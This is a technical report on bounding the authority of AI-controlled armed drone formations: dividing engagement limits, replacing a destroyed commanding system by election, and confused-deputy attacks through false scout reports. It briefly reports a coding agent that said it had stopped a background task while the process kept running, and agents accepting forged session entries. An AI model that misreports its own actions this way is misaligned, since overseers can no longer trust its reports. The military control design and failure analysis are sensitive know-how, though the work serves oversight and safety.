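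Differences between software versions can also widen a grant, and they are easier to overlook. Suppose C adds a field that forbids attacks within 500 metres of a building, and D1 has older software that doesn't recognise the field. If D1 ignores the field, the grant becomes wider even though every signature is valid, so D1 has to reject the whole grant. Birgisson and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a storage service adds a delete command after it has issued credentials. Because old credentials that never mentioned operations would then permit deletion, Birgisson and colleagues advise refusing the new command unless a credential explicitly allows it. Likewise, a drone that receives a new weapon or attack mode in a software update should not use it unless its grant explicitly allows it.

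## Dividing limits that can be counted

The containment rule lets C give all six of the commander's engagements to each of G1, G2 and G3. The three groups can then make 12 attacks with one munition per drone, or 18 if the drones carry enough munitions.

A rule that compares each grant only with the one above it can't stop subordinate units from together exceeding a limit on engagements. Each attack uses up part of that limit, whereas flying over a permitted area doesn't use up the area. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe the same problem with money in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Two AI agents can each receive a copy of the same narrow permission, and both may then spend the last dollar.

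Some current designs leave the gap open on purpose. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for signed delegation between AI agents, puts a budget in each token as a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The program that checks a token doesn't add up what the agents have spent, and the protocol leaves that to the software that runs them. AgentCap requires a child's budget to be no larger than its parent's, which protects the total only if the system also deducts the child's budget from the parent's. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier project, Token Budgets, that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems, though some may not have come from delegation.

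### The sum condition

The missing condition covers all the grants that one machine signs. Suppose a machine receives b engagements. It passes b₁, b₂, … bₙ to the n machines below it, uses u itself, and keeps k for later. Then it must always be true that

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + u + k ≤ b

C satisfies this if it gives each of the three groups two engagements and keeps none, or gives each group one and keeps three. It fails if it gives each group six, because the total of 18 exceeds its limit of six.

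If every machine obeys the condition, the whole formation stays within the root grant. A drone with one engagement makes at most one attack, so G1's drones together make at most as many attacks as G1 handed out. Adding any attacks G1 makes itself still keeps the total within G1's share. The same addition one level up gives at most six attacks for everything below C. The argument works for any number of layers.

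C also has to read the remaining count and subtract from it in one indivisible step. If it handles requests from G1 and G2 at the same time, it might read "2 left" for both and grant two to each, for a total of four. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, requires this "atomic" accounting along with the sum condition.

D1's enforcement point can't check any of this, because it has only the three grants in its own chain and no record of what else C has signed. The check has to happen where C signs, in a component that is outside the AI model and holds both the signing key and the balance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly has infrastructure, rather than the software agent, track ceilings on things like irreversible effects. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, treats a child's budget as a loan. It refuses a loan larger than what the parent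 has left, and returns the loan to the parent when the child retires. However, its guarantee about budgets covers only one batch of loans at a time, unlike its guarantee about permissions, which covers the whole tree of agents.

Numbering the engagements would make cheating or mistakes easier to find. Zhu and Wang do this in their proof by giving every unit of a budget its own identity. The commander's root grant could list engagements 1 to 6, and C could give numbers 1 and 2 to G1, 3 and 4 to G2, and 5 and 6 to G3. A drone still couldn't tell whether C had given number 3 to two groups, but the groups would notice if they compared grants.

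### Escrow, demarcation and bounded counters

Database designers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes how many slow orders can draw on the same warehouse stock without locking one another out. Each order first sets aside a quantity in escrow. Until the order goes through or the customer cancels it, the final stock is uncertain, so the database tracks the lowest and highest possible values and tests each new order against the worse one.

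In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100 and a first order sets aside 50. A second order is for another 50, on condition that at least 20 remain. The database rejects it, because nothing would remain if both orders went through. It accepts an order for 20 that requires at least 30 to remain. An order that goes through returns whatever it set aside and didn't use, and a cancelled order returns everything. If drones shared a limit on attacks this way, an attack in progress would count against the limit until someone knew it hadn't been carried out.

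O'Neil designed the method for a single database. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) divides a limit among several places. In its first example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base receives a lower limit of 50, so it can send away 30 aircraft without asking the other. The bases can change these limits later, but one must raise its limit before the other may lower its own by the same amount.

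With engagements, tightening means lowering a ceiling. If G2 needs a third engagement, G1 lowers its own ceiling from 2 to 1 and then sends G2 a message allowing it to go from 2 to 3. Between the two steps the formation is allowed five engagements, and it is never allowed more than six. If the message never arrives, one engagement goes unused but the limit holds. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that lost messages can't break the constraint. Late or reordered messages can't break it either, because each one specifies a change rather than a new value.

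A message that arrives twice is more dangerous, because G2 would raise its ceiling twice for a single reduction by G1. An enemy can cause this by recording a signed radio message and resending it. G2 could keep a list of the messages it has already acted on, but the bounded counter avoids the problem more neatly.

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, developed this counter for data centres on different continents. Each site holds a number of rights, and each right allows it to change the shared counter by one. For a mission, one right is one engagement. What a unit has left is

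initial share + transfers in − transfers out − use

All four numbers are running totals that never fall. When two units exchange records, they keep the larger value of each total, so an old or repeated message changes nothing. Only G1 writes the totals for what G1 has used and given away, so its copy of them is always current. Its record may not yet include a transfer from another unit, but then G1 only counts fewer engagements than it has.

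The formula also shows why the total is safe. Adding it up over all three groups cancels the transfers, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so what the groups have left plus what they have used equals the initial six. While a transfer message is on its way, the groups can use fewer than six.

Balegas and colleagues tested the counter in three Amazon data centres, in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. They set it to 6,000 and had clients subtract from it until the rights ran out. With an ordinary replicated counter, the clients checked that the value was positive before each subtraction but still exceeded the limit, because other clients subtracted between the check and the update. The overrun grew with the number of clients. The bounded counter never exceeded the limit, and neither did a version that sent every request to one data centre.

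Most operations were fast. The slow ones came when a site had run short and needed rights from another site, which happened more often when few rights were left. A data centre with 2,000 rights can work for a long time before it needs more, but a mission with six engagements to divide among twelve armed drones is short from the start.

### An engagement out of reach

Suppose C gives each group two engagements and keeps none. By 14:30 the groups have made five attacks.

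| Group | Initial share | Transfers in | Transfers out | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

G2 now finds a third tank. If the groups are in contact, G1 records one transfer out and notifies G2, which records one transfer in. G1 then has none left and G2 has one, so the sixth attack can go ahead.

But suppose the enemy has been jamming G1 since shortly after its first attack. C can refuse G2's request, in which case the tank may escape and the mission may end with an engagement unused. Or C can sign a new grant for G2, but if G1 finds a target of its own, it will attack under a valid grant and the formation will have made seven attacks.

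A better protocol can't avoid this choice. Zhu and Wang show why for an engagement that hasn't been allocated in advance. Suppose G1 and G2 are cut off from each other and each must be free to use the last engagement. G1 can't tell whether G2 is attacking or doing nothing, so if it may attack when G2 is doing nothing, it will also attack when G2 is attacking. The same is true of G2, so there is a case in which both attack. A unit can act alone without risking going over the total only if it has an engagement that nobody else can use, and that engagement is wasted if the unit doesn't need it.

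C can still choose how many engagements to risk wasting. If it gives each group one engagement and keeps three, losing contact with G1 wastes at most one. But each group then needs a link to C before its second attack, and if C is destroyed, three engagements cannot be used until a replacement can account for them.

At the other extreme, C could give out no shares. In *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data AI agents may see, every grant that descends from the same root draws on one shared account. No allowance would sit unused in a group that doesn't need it, but each drone would need a link to the account before every attack. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, combines the two approaches by reserving a sub-agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and also charging each payment to the parent.

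FactGate keeps a separate account for each root grant. If the mission ran late and the commander signed a new root grant for another six engagements, the formation could use those six plus any left from the old grant, unless the old grant had expired or every drone had received its cancellation.

### When a lost share can be used again

G1's grant expires at 14:50. After that, G1 can't start an attack, but C still can't assume that G1's engagement is unused and give it to G2. G1 may have attacked at 14:40, while out of contact, and C would have no record of it.

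Zhu and Wang describe the same error with payments. Two workers, A and B, may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, and after a while the controlling program assumes that A has failed and refunds A's unit. B spends the refunded unit, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments when they were authorized to make two, although each step looked reasonable at the time. Waiting longer before the refund wouldn't solve the problem, because a reply can always arrive even later.

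To reuse G1's engagement safely, C must know that G1 can't use it in the future and hasn't already used it. C can infer the first from expiry once any munition already in flight has landed. For the second, C needs evidence, such as a signed reading of the counters in G1's group when contact returns, or the recovery of the drones with their charges still on board. O'Neil has a similar rule for a company doing business across several continents when a hurricane or revolution cuts its communications. The escrow officer returns the money only when it is clear that the other side hasn't completed the deal in good faith.

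Balegas and colleagues write that a system can recover the rights of a data centre that has failed permanently, since the other sites have a record of them. This works less well for drones, because the other groups' latest record may be older than G1's last attack. If that attack destroyed a tank, it can't be treated as if it had never happened, the way a database can treat updates lost with a data centre. It is also hard to tell from a distance whether G1 has crashed or is only being jammed.

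In Zhu and Wang's own bookkeeping, each unit of a budget is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

When D1 prepares an attack, the engagement would move from available to reserved. It would become quarantined just before the release command goes out, and committed when the system confirms the attack. It could return to available only with proof that the attack didn't happen and no longer can. If nobody ever finds out whether the attack happened, the commander can declare the engagement forfeited, and it stays out of use for the rest of the mission.

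Zhu and Wang checked the design with two programs that explore possible sequences of events, and with software processes that they deliberately crashed. The tests caught an intentionally faulty version that gave refunds after a timeout. This is good evidence for the logic, but the guarantee depends on every payment (or attack) passing through a trustworthy gateway, and the tests didn't involve weapons. The design also has a military drawback that it wouldn't have in a bank. An enemy who jams the confirmation of each attack can make the formation write off engagements it never used, though not exceed its limit.

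### Why a grant needs a counter

A digital grant is only data and is easy to copy. After D1 has used its one engagement, its grant is unchanged. The signatures still verify and the window is still open. If the enforcement point checked only the chain, D1 could attack again with the same grant for as long as it had munitions. The system therefore needs a record that D1 has used its engagement.

The natural place to keep the count is D1's enforcement point, in memory that the AI model can't write to and that a restart doesn't reset. The enforcement point should reduce the count before it sends the release command. If the power fails between the two steps, D1 loses an engagement it never used. If the order were reversed, D1 might attack, restart and attack again without the first attack being counted.

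A one-way attack drone hardly needs this counter, because it can only explode once. But G1 holds two engagements and has four armed drones. If it signed a grant of one engagement for each drone, all four would find a valid chain and an unused counter. A counter that limits what G1 can sign is therefore more important. If G1's key is in a protected chip, the chip could also hold the balance, subtract each grant from it, and refuse to sign once the balance reaches zero. An enemy who extracted the key could bypass this counter and keep signing grants until G1's own grant expired.

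If a grant doesn't name its recipient, two drones could also each present a copy to their own enforcement points, and neither counter would register the other drone's attack. Naming the recipient's key, as the grants in the example do, prevents this. Zhu and Wang give each transfer between groups a unique identifier and a named recipient, and the recipient's records block a second import. Without that block, G2 could turn one spare engagement from G1 into several by processing the message repeatedly.

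### Areas, time windows and risk

Areas and time windows usually need only the containment rule. If C gives G1 and G2 the same area, they still can't attack outside the commander's box. C may still want to divide the area, because two groups in one place might use two engagements on the same tank, or collide.

A sharp border can interrupt an attack. Suppose a tank moves from 4.9 km east to 5.1 km east while one of G1's drones is approaching it. The drone has to break off, and G2 may have no drone nearby or no engagement left. C could let the two areas overlap between 4.5 and 5.5 km, so that either group could finish the attack. If the groups then lose contact, both may attack the tank, but each group's attacks count against its own share, so the limit of six still holds.

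Time windows work in much the same way. Three groups can each hold a 60-minute window, and the mission still ends at 15:00. The sum condition applies only if the commander limits a total, such as three hours of flying time for the whole formation. If C gives the groups consecutive windows so that only one is active at a time, their clocks have to agree. If G1's clock were 20 seconds slow, G1 would still be attacking when G2 began. A gap between windows longer than the largest likely clock error would prevent this.

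Some missions have several countable limits, and each needs its own balance. If the commander allows six engagements but at most two near a village, a group with engagements left for open country can't use them near the village. Zhu and Wang apply the same rule to budgets in general, and forbid exchanging one kind of budget unit for another unless someone has separately authorized it.

Risk is harder to divide. Suppose the commander accepts at most a 6 percent chance that the mission harms any civilian, and C allows each of the three groups 2 percent. This division is safe because the chance that at least one group harms a civilian is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. If all three groups fail in exactly the same situations, it is only 2 percent.

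This assumes that each group's 2 percent is correct, which is hard to establish for recognition software in a new environment. It also covers only whether any harm occurs, not how much. With independent errors, the chance that all three groups harm civilians is 0.0008 percent. If they all use the same software and it mistakes tractors for tanks, that chance could be as high as 2 percent, or 2,500 times as high. A commander worried about that outcome would need a separate limit for it.

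### A collective budget for eight drones

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for governing military AI agents that includes a risk allowance of this sort. Each action receives a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. An agent adds up its scores, and when the total reaches its "irreversibility budget", it pauses until a human re-authorizes it. A second budget limits the formation's total, which is the sum of its agents' totals.

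In Sahoo's worked example, eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, and the formation has a budget of 25.0. The drones' budgets add up to 40, so the formation could exceed its budget by 15 without any drone exceeding its own. The formation's maximum total is a little higher than 40, because a drone pauses only after reaching 5.0. A drone at 4.9 could still take an action that scores 1.0 and end at 5.9.

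It can be reasonable to set individual limits that add up to more than the total, because a busy drone can then use an allowance that idle drones don't need. But something then has to add up the eight drones' totals during the mission and stop them before they exceed the collective limit, which is only possible while they are in contact. Sahoo gives a formula for the collective total but no procedure for dividing it among drones that can't communicate.

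Other parts of the framework limit how long an overrun can continue. The drones have to synchronise with the operator every 15 minutes, and a drone that misses a checkpoint may take only reversible actions. However, the budgets themselves do not prevent the drones from using all 40 before the first checkpoint.

The framework also has a control score, which is the lowest of six measures. One of them is the fraction of the individual budget that remains, but none measures the collective budget. When the score falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Sahoo's example has one score for the whole formation, shown on the commander's dashboard, and the paper doesn't explain how the budgets of eight drones combine into it. A drone that has used more than 2.0 of its budget of 5.0 has less than 0.6 of it left, so if each drone calculated and enforced its own score on board, none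 could go beyond 3.0. The formation would then stay at 24 or below, even without a link. That seems to be a lucky result of the numbers, and no drone would ever reach its budget of 5.0.

A simple repair, based on the sum condition, would be to give each drone a budget of 2.0 and hold the remaining 9.0 in reserve for drones that are in contact and request more. Since eight times 2.0 plus 9.0 is 25.0, the collective limit would hold through any loss of communication, provided that each drone checked its total before each action.

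Sahoo worked the example out on paper and lists calibration of the measures as a limitation. The scores need to be calibrated before anyone relies on their sum, because adding them treats two actions that score 0.5 as equal to one authorization to release a weapon. A budget of 25.0 would also permit 25 such authorizations for armed drones, so a commander who wants at most six attacks still has to count attacks.

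## Losing and replacing the commanding system

C is an obvious target, because the three groups depend on it for new grants and changes of plan. The enemy might destroy it, capture it or jam its radio, and the groups may not know which. Silence could mean either destruction or jamming. A timeout is only a guess that something is wrong, as Kleppmann writes in *How to do distributed locking* (2016). A captured C may not fall silent, since the enemy could make it keep sending orders.

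### Whether grants outlive C

If the enemy destroys C at 14:25, D1's enforcement point can still verify every signature in its chain, because none of the checks involves contacting C. D1 may attack until its grant ends at 14:35, and G1 may write new grants for its drones until 14:50. In this report, the survival rule means that signed grants stay valid until they expire, even if the commanding system is destroyed, unless designers add a way to end them early.

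Under the alternative, the lapse rule, a drone also needs a recent signed message from C before it can attack. The message works like a lease, which Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed leases for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation can use its copy until the lease runs out, and then has to check with the server again. It must stop a little early, to allow for the time the lease took to arrive and for differences between clocks:

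usable time = length of lease − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If C sends D1 a 60-second lease that takes 2 seconds to arrive, and their clocks may differ by 3 seconds, D1 can rely on it for 55 seconds. Gray and Cheriton concluded that about 10 seconds was a good lease length for files, since longer leases saved little more traffic and caused longer delays after a crash. If armed drones used 10-second leases, an enemy could disarm the whole formation by jamming it for 10 seconds.

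That is the military case for the survival rule. Destroying C would have the same effect. The safety case for the lapse rule is that C may have been the only machine with information that would justify calling off an attack. If friendly troops entered the western half at 14:24 and only C had that information, D1's grant would still pass every check at 14:30. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) uses the term "ghost execution" for a related failure, where valid credentials keep authorizing actions after their purpose has ended.

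A person granting a power of attorney can choose in advance whether it will outlast their mental capacity. An ordinary one traditionally ends when they lose capacity, while a durable one continues. A commander could make a similar choice in the root grant. For example, authority to attack tanks that have crossed a certain river could survive the loss of C, while authority for all other attacks lapses after five minutes. This fits the advice of Bucci and colleagues, who accept acting on unconfirmed authority only where designers have explicitly justified it.

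Neither rule helps much if the enemy captures C intact, because a captured C can keep sending leases. The commander has to cancel C's grant, but every drone's chain runs through C, so the cancellation also disarms groups the enemy hasn't captured. The drones could instead reject only what C signed after its capture, but C writes the signing time itself, so the enemy could backdate new grants. The drones would need an independent record of which grants C had issued before its capture.

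### Orphaned subordinates

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI agents in organisations, uses the term "orphaned instances" for sub-agents that keep running with nobody governing them after the supervising agent that launched them has ended. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents, that agents stop by themselves after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. If the enemy destroys C, C cannot pass on a shutdown, so the formation has to rely mainly on time limits.

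Even an orderly shutdown can miss a subordinate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents in isolated software containers. In all five runs, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and deleted the task from its list, but the process was still running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them. In a separate test, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned workspace if and only if its parent could, in all 45 runs. A sub-agent whose parent had this access could therefore keep all of it if it went on running after the parent stopped.

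These were programs on a computer, and five runs can't show how often the failure would occur. But a commanding system could easily make the same mistake if it counted a drone as stopped as soon as it sent the stop command. The system should first wait for a signed confirmation from the drone's enforcement point.

Somebody must also have the right to stop an orphan. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) proposes that only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may terminate it. The rule is meant to prevent sub-agents from terminating others launched by the same parent, which the paper showed was possible in OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. In the example mission, C is both the main agent and the direct parent of the group leaders G1, G2 and G3, so once C is gone, the rule allows no machine to stop them. The proposal permits explicit exceptions, and the commander would need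 to write one for headquarters or for C's successor.

### Choosing a successor

The commander can name a successor in the root grant, for example G1, then G2 if G1 is lost too. This needs no vote, and investigators can later see who was supposed to be in charge. However, G1 has to decide when C is gone, and if C is only jammed, both may give orders. C could stop commanding if it heard nothing from G1 for 60 seconds, and G1 could wait longer than that before taking over. This works only if their clocks run at nearly the same rate and no order arrives late. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which a network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

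Authority can also return to the human commander, who signs a new root grant for another machine. This is the safest choice when the link works, because a person can reconsider whether the mission should still go ahead. If the enemy has jammed the link, the formation has to wait, and the tanks may be gone before the new grant arrives.

A majority of units can elect a new commander without a link to headquarters or a correct guess about C. Data centres have long used such elections. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a method by which several servers keep identical records and choose a leader. *SwarmRaft* (2025) applies consensus methods to coordinating drone swarms where satellite navigation is degraded.

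### An election with G3 isolated

Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. The leader sends regular signals, and a server that receives none for a randomly chosen interval starts an election. It raises its term number by one, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. The random intervals make it unlikely that several candidates start together and split the vote. Ongaro and Ousterhout suggest intervals of 150 to 300 milliseconds for servers. Drones on a poor radio link would need longer, perhaps 10 to 20 seconds.

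Suppose the commander appointed C for term 1 and gave G1, G2 and G3 one vote each. The enemy destroys C and jams G3 at the same time.

| Time | What happens | G1's term | G2's term | G3's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:25:00 | C's signals stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14:25:12 | G1 votes for itself and asks for votes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14:25:13 | G2 votes for G1, which wins | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 14:25:17 | G3 votes for itself and gets no answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
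| 14:27:00 | G3 has tried seven more times | 2 | 2 | 9 |

G3 can't win, because it needs two votes and has only its own. Two candidates can't win the same term either, since each would need two votes and the three voters have only one each. A voter stores its vote in permanent memory before replying, so it can't vote again after a restart.

A candidate needs votes from a majority of all the voters, including any that are missing. If C had a vote too, there would be four voters and a candidate would need three votes, so G1 and G2 could not replace C while G3 was isolated. The commander therefore has to fix the list of voters before the mission.

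When the jamming stops, G3 asks for votes in term 10. A Raft server that sees a higher term number adopts it, so G1 gives up command and another election follows. If G1 and G2 have anything in their records newer than G3's, they will refuse to vote for G3, and one of them will soon win. The interruption is short but unwelcome in combat. A designer could avoid most of it by having G3 check that it can reach a majority before it raises its term number.

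Isolation does not disarm G3 under the survival rule. It can still use its own two engagements in its own area.

### Two commanders at once

Suppose C was only jammed and returns at 14:35. Its software has no record of the election, so C keeps issuing orders while G1 does the same.

Kleppmann describes this problem with files. A program obtains a lock, which gives it the sole right to change a file for a limited time, and then freezes for several minutes. Its lock expires and another program obtains one. When the first program resumes, it still writes to the file. Checking the time just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program might freeze between the check and the write. Kleppmann's solution is to number the locks, so that the first program holds number 33 and the second holds 34. Once the storage system has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any with 33.

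Term numbers do the same for commanders. C marks its orders with term 1, and G1 marks its own with term 2. Each unit's enforcement point stores the highest term it has received and rejects orders with a lower one. When C learns of term 2, it stops commanding.

The protection fails for a unit that hasn't yet received the higher number. If the enemy has cut off C and G3 together, G3 has received only term 1 and will obey C, while G1 commands G2. This is tolerable as long as C only directs the two engagements G3 already has. It is more dangerous if C gave each group one engagement and kept three in reserve. C could then give all three to G3 while G1 gave the same three to G2, and the formation could make nine attacks.

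To prevent this, a drone could reject any engagement order from the reserve unless two of the three group leaders had signed the transfer. C can reach only G3, so it could not get the second signature.

New term numbers need signatures too. Otherwise the enemy could broadcast an order marked term 1,000,000, and the drones would reject every genuine order after it. Raft doesn't defend against this, because it assumes that servers fail only by stopping, not by sending false or conflicting messages. If the enemy captured G2, it could make G2 vote for both G1 and G3 in term 2. Each would have two valid votes, and the drones could not use the term number to choose between them. The usual protocols that tolerate one compromised member need at least four members, so three group leaders are too few.

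### What a successor may sign

Winning an election does not give G1 any authority over the eastern half of the box. C's grant names C's key, which G1 doesn't have. G1's own grant covers the western half and two engagements, and under the containment rule G1 can't grant more than that. G2 can't confer C's authority by voting for G1, because G2 doesn't hold it either. Copying C's key to all three group leaders would let G1 sign as C, but it would also give the enemy three more places to steal the key, and nobody could tell afterwards which machine had signed a grant.

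The commander should therefore write the succession into the root grant. The grant could state that a group leader with signed votes from two of the three group leaders may act as commander from term 2 onwards. Drones would then accept a chain that runs directly from the commander to G1, provided the votes come with it. The successor's envelope could be narrower than C's, for example allowing it to move drones between groups but not to start attacks in a new area. The risk of such standby authority is that two compromised group leaders could activate it while C is still working.

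The successor also has to share C's limit of six engagements. If C gave two to each group and G1 started again from six, the formation could make twelve attacks. Gray and Cheriton's file server has the same problem after a crash, because it must honour the leases it granted before. If it has lost the list, it can wait for the length of the longest lease it ever granted, provided it has stored that length. A successor can't rely on waiting, because an expired grant may already have led to an attack that counts towards the limit.

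So G1 needs C's records. In Raft, an entry counts as committed once a majority has stored it, and a server does not vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than its own. Any two majorities share at least one member, so every new leader has all the committed entries. C should likewise store each grant with two group leaders before sending it out. If C sent the grant first and was destroyed before storing it, G1 might hand out the same engagements again.

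Suppose C gave each group one engagement, kept three, and later gave G2 one of those three. The record shows four engagements allotted, so G1 may hand out the remaining two. If the record is lost, the safe assumption is that C had allotted all six. G1 could then still direct the groups' existing engagements but couldn't issue new ones.

G1 must also check that the record is genuine. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to the saved sessions of their three coding agents and then resumed the sessions. In all eight of its runs, each agent loaded the forged entry as if the user had written it. In the mission, a forged entry might falsely record an engagement as unused, so C should sign each entry when making it.

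### Authority that is valid but not usable

All the checks on D1's chain concern authority granted earlier. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates this from the authority an agent may exercise now. It uses D for everything an agent's delegation chain permits and E(t) for what the agent may do at time t. E(t) always lies within D, but it can become empty while every credential stays valid.

A program outside the AI model computes E(t) at each request. It starts with D and removes whatever the current policy forbids, given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it in the chain. Each agent's condition can be normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. "Unavailable" means that a required report is missing, unverifiable or too old, in which case the program denies the request by default.

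In the main example, a user delegates through two agents to a third, which may read and write a resource. The policy makes writing, but not reading, depend on the first agent's condition. If a monitor reports that the first agent is degraded, or if the report about that agent is out of date, the third agent can still read but can no longer write.

In the example mission, this could combine the survival and lapse rules. If C is destroyed, reports about it soon become too old. A policy that makes C relevant to attacking but not to scouting would then stop D1's attacks and leave it watching the road. A policy that makes C relevant only to new grants would let D1 finish its task but stop G1 from arming another drone.

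A problem with one agent can also lead to restrictions on agents further up the chain. If D1 receives deceptive data, the policy can limit what G1 does on the basis of D1's work, while G1's other drones carry on. This can contain the problem without disarming every unit.

Khan and Syed argue for five properties from the system's definitions and work through six decisions on paper, but they did not build or test the system. The main property, that E(t) never exceeds D, holds because the program can only remove permissions when it computes E(t). The paper provides no evidence about how quickly the system would react, how many attacks it would stop or how often it would block legitimate work.

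It would also depend on something else to detect that C had been captured. It applies a new report only to the next request and does not cancel an action already under way. Reid and colleagues think that a change of permission during a task must interrupt the agent. For a drone that has begun its dive, such an interruption could prevent the attack.

### How armies replace a commander

Armies settle succession in advance. A US Army operations order normally includes the succession of command, and if it doesn't, Army regulations pass command to the next senior eligible soldier present. The new commander's authority comes from those rules and from higher headquarters, not from the previous commander personally, just as G1's authority to replace C should come from the root grant. Orders already given generally stand until somebody changes them, which resembles the survival rule, except that soldiers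 can notice when an order no longer makes sense.

Soldiers don't vote for a new commander because rank determines who takes over. Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried ranking in Raft too, with each candidate giving way to any candidate of higher rank, but they dropped it after repeatedly finding awkward cases. If a higher-ranked server failed, a lower-ranked one had to step in again, but doing so too early could set back the election. People can usually sort out such confusion by talking to each other.

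The human commander can be lost too. Bucci and colleagues propose a scheme in which authority passes to a previously designated person when the original one stops responding. If the original person is present but impaired, the system does not treat new instructions from them as authoritative. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should decide that somebody is impaired. For the example mission, the ground crew could load a deputy's public key into every drone before take-off, so that the deputy could cancel the root grant or sign a new one. The drones would also need a rule for when to accept the deputy's signature, or the formation could end up with two human commanders as well.

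## Confused deputies: units that use their own authority for someone else's request

If an enemy controls one machine in a formation, and that machine can get an armed drone to attack for it, the enemy doesn't need a stolen key or a wider grant of authority. The drone would then be a confused deputy, a party that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacked that authority.

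### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX. The staff had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could update STAT, but that directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

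Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler couldn't block writes to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't block all writes to SYSX either, since some customers might have a legitimate claim to a file in it. It could block writes to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

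The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler more permission. Drone software could go wrong in the same way. A rule that makes a drone dive at whatever the scout reports is harmless while the drone carries a camera, but becomes dangerous when somebody fits an explosive charge without changing the rule.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission over SYSX, but no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

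### Why D1's own grant can't settle the matter

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Let U be the requester and D the deputy, and let Priv(U) and Priv(D) be the rights they hold. Each right is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r. There is a confused deputy if

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U),
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D),
3. U sends D a request, and
4. as a consequence of the request, D carries out o on r.

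In Hardy's case, o is writing and r is BILL.

A check of the deputy's own grant tests only the second condition, which holds in every case of a confused deputy. Suppose D1 could attack the same tank at the same minute either because G1 ordered it or because D9, the drone with no grant, asked for it. If D1's enforcement point reads only D1's grant and the requested action, its input is identical in both cases, so it must allow both or refuse both, even with better signatures.

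Gallo derives a trade-off from the argument. A system can't combine these three properties:

- It decides only by what a unit holds.
- Its units have authority of their own, besides what arrives with a request.
- It is safe from confused deputies.

A drone that must work out of contact needs its own authority. To keep it from becoming a confused deputy, the decision to release a weapon must depend partly on what prompted the request.

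### A false report in the example mission

At 14:28 G1 receives a report, apparently from its unarmed scout, of a tank 1.6 km east and 4.8 km north. The object is a farmer's tractor. The scout's software may have made a mistake, or the enemy may have captured the scout or be imitating it by radio. G1's AI model reads the report and assigns D1 to destroy the tank. D1 flies there, and at 14:30 its own model requests weapon release.

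| Check at D1's enforcement point | Result |
|---|---|
| D1's key matches its grant | Passes |
| The commander, C and G1 signed the three grants | Passes |
| Each envelope lies inside the one above | Passes |
| Time and position fit D1's grant | Passes |
| D1 has an engagement left | Passes |
| The target is a tank | Passes if the check relies on the report, or if D1's software makes the same mistake |

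Only the last check could save the farmer, and only if D1 examines the target itself. None of the checks applies to the scout, although D1 would not have attacked without the scout's report.

Signed reports would stop an enemy without the scout's key from impersonating it, but they wouldn't stop false reports from a captured scout, which still has its key, or from a scout that is mistaken.

If we count a report as a request, D1 fits Gallo's definition of a confused deputy. But D1 would also fit it if the tank were real, because the scout would still lack the right to attack, and D1 would still have that right and use it because of the report. The four conditions therefore describe ordinary reconnaissance too, and a rule that blocked everything they cover would make scouts pointless.

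### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, so the attack can't begin. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT. Miller and colleagues also list help in preventing confused deputies as one of the main advantages of capabilities over lists of who may access what.

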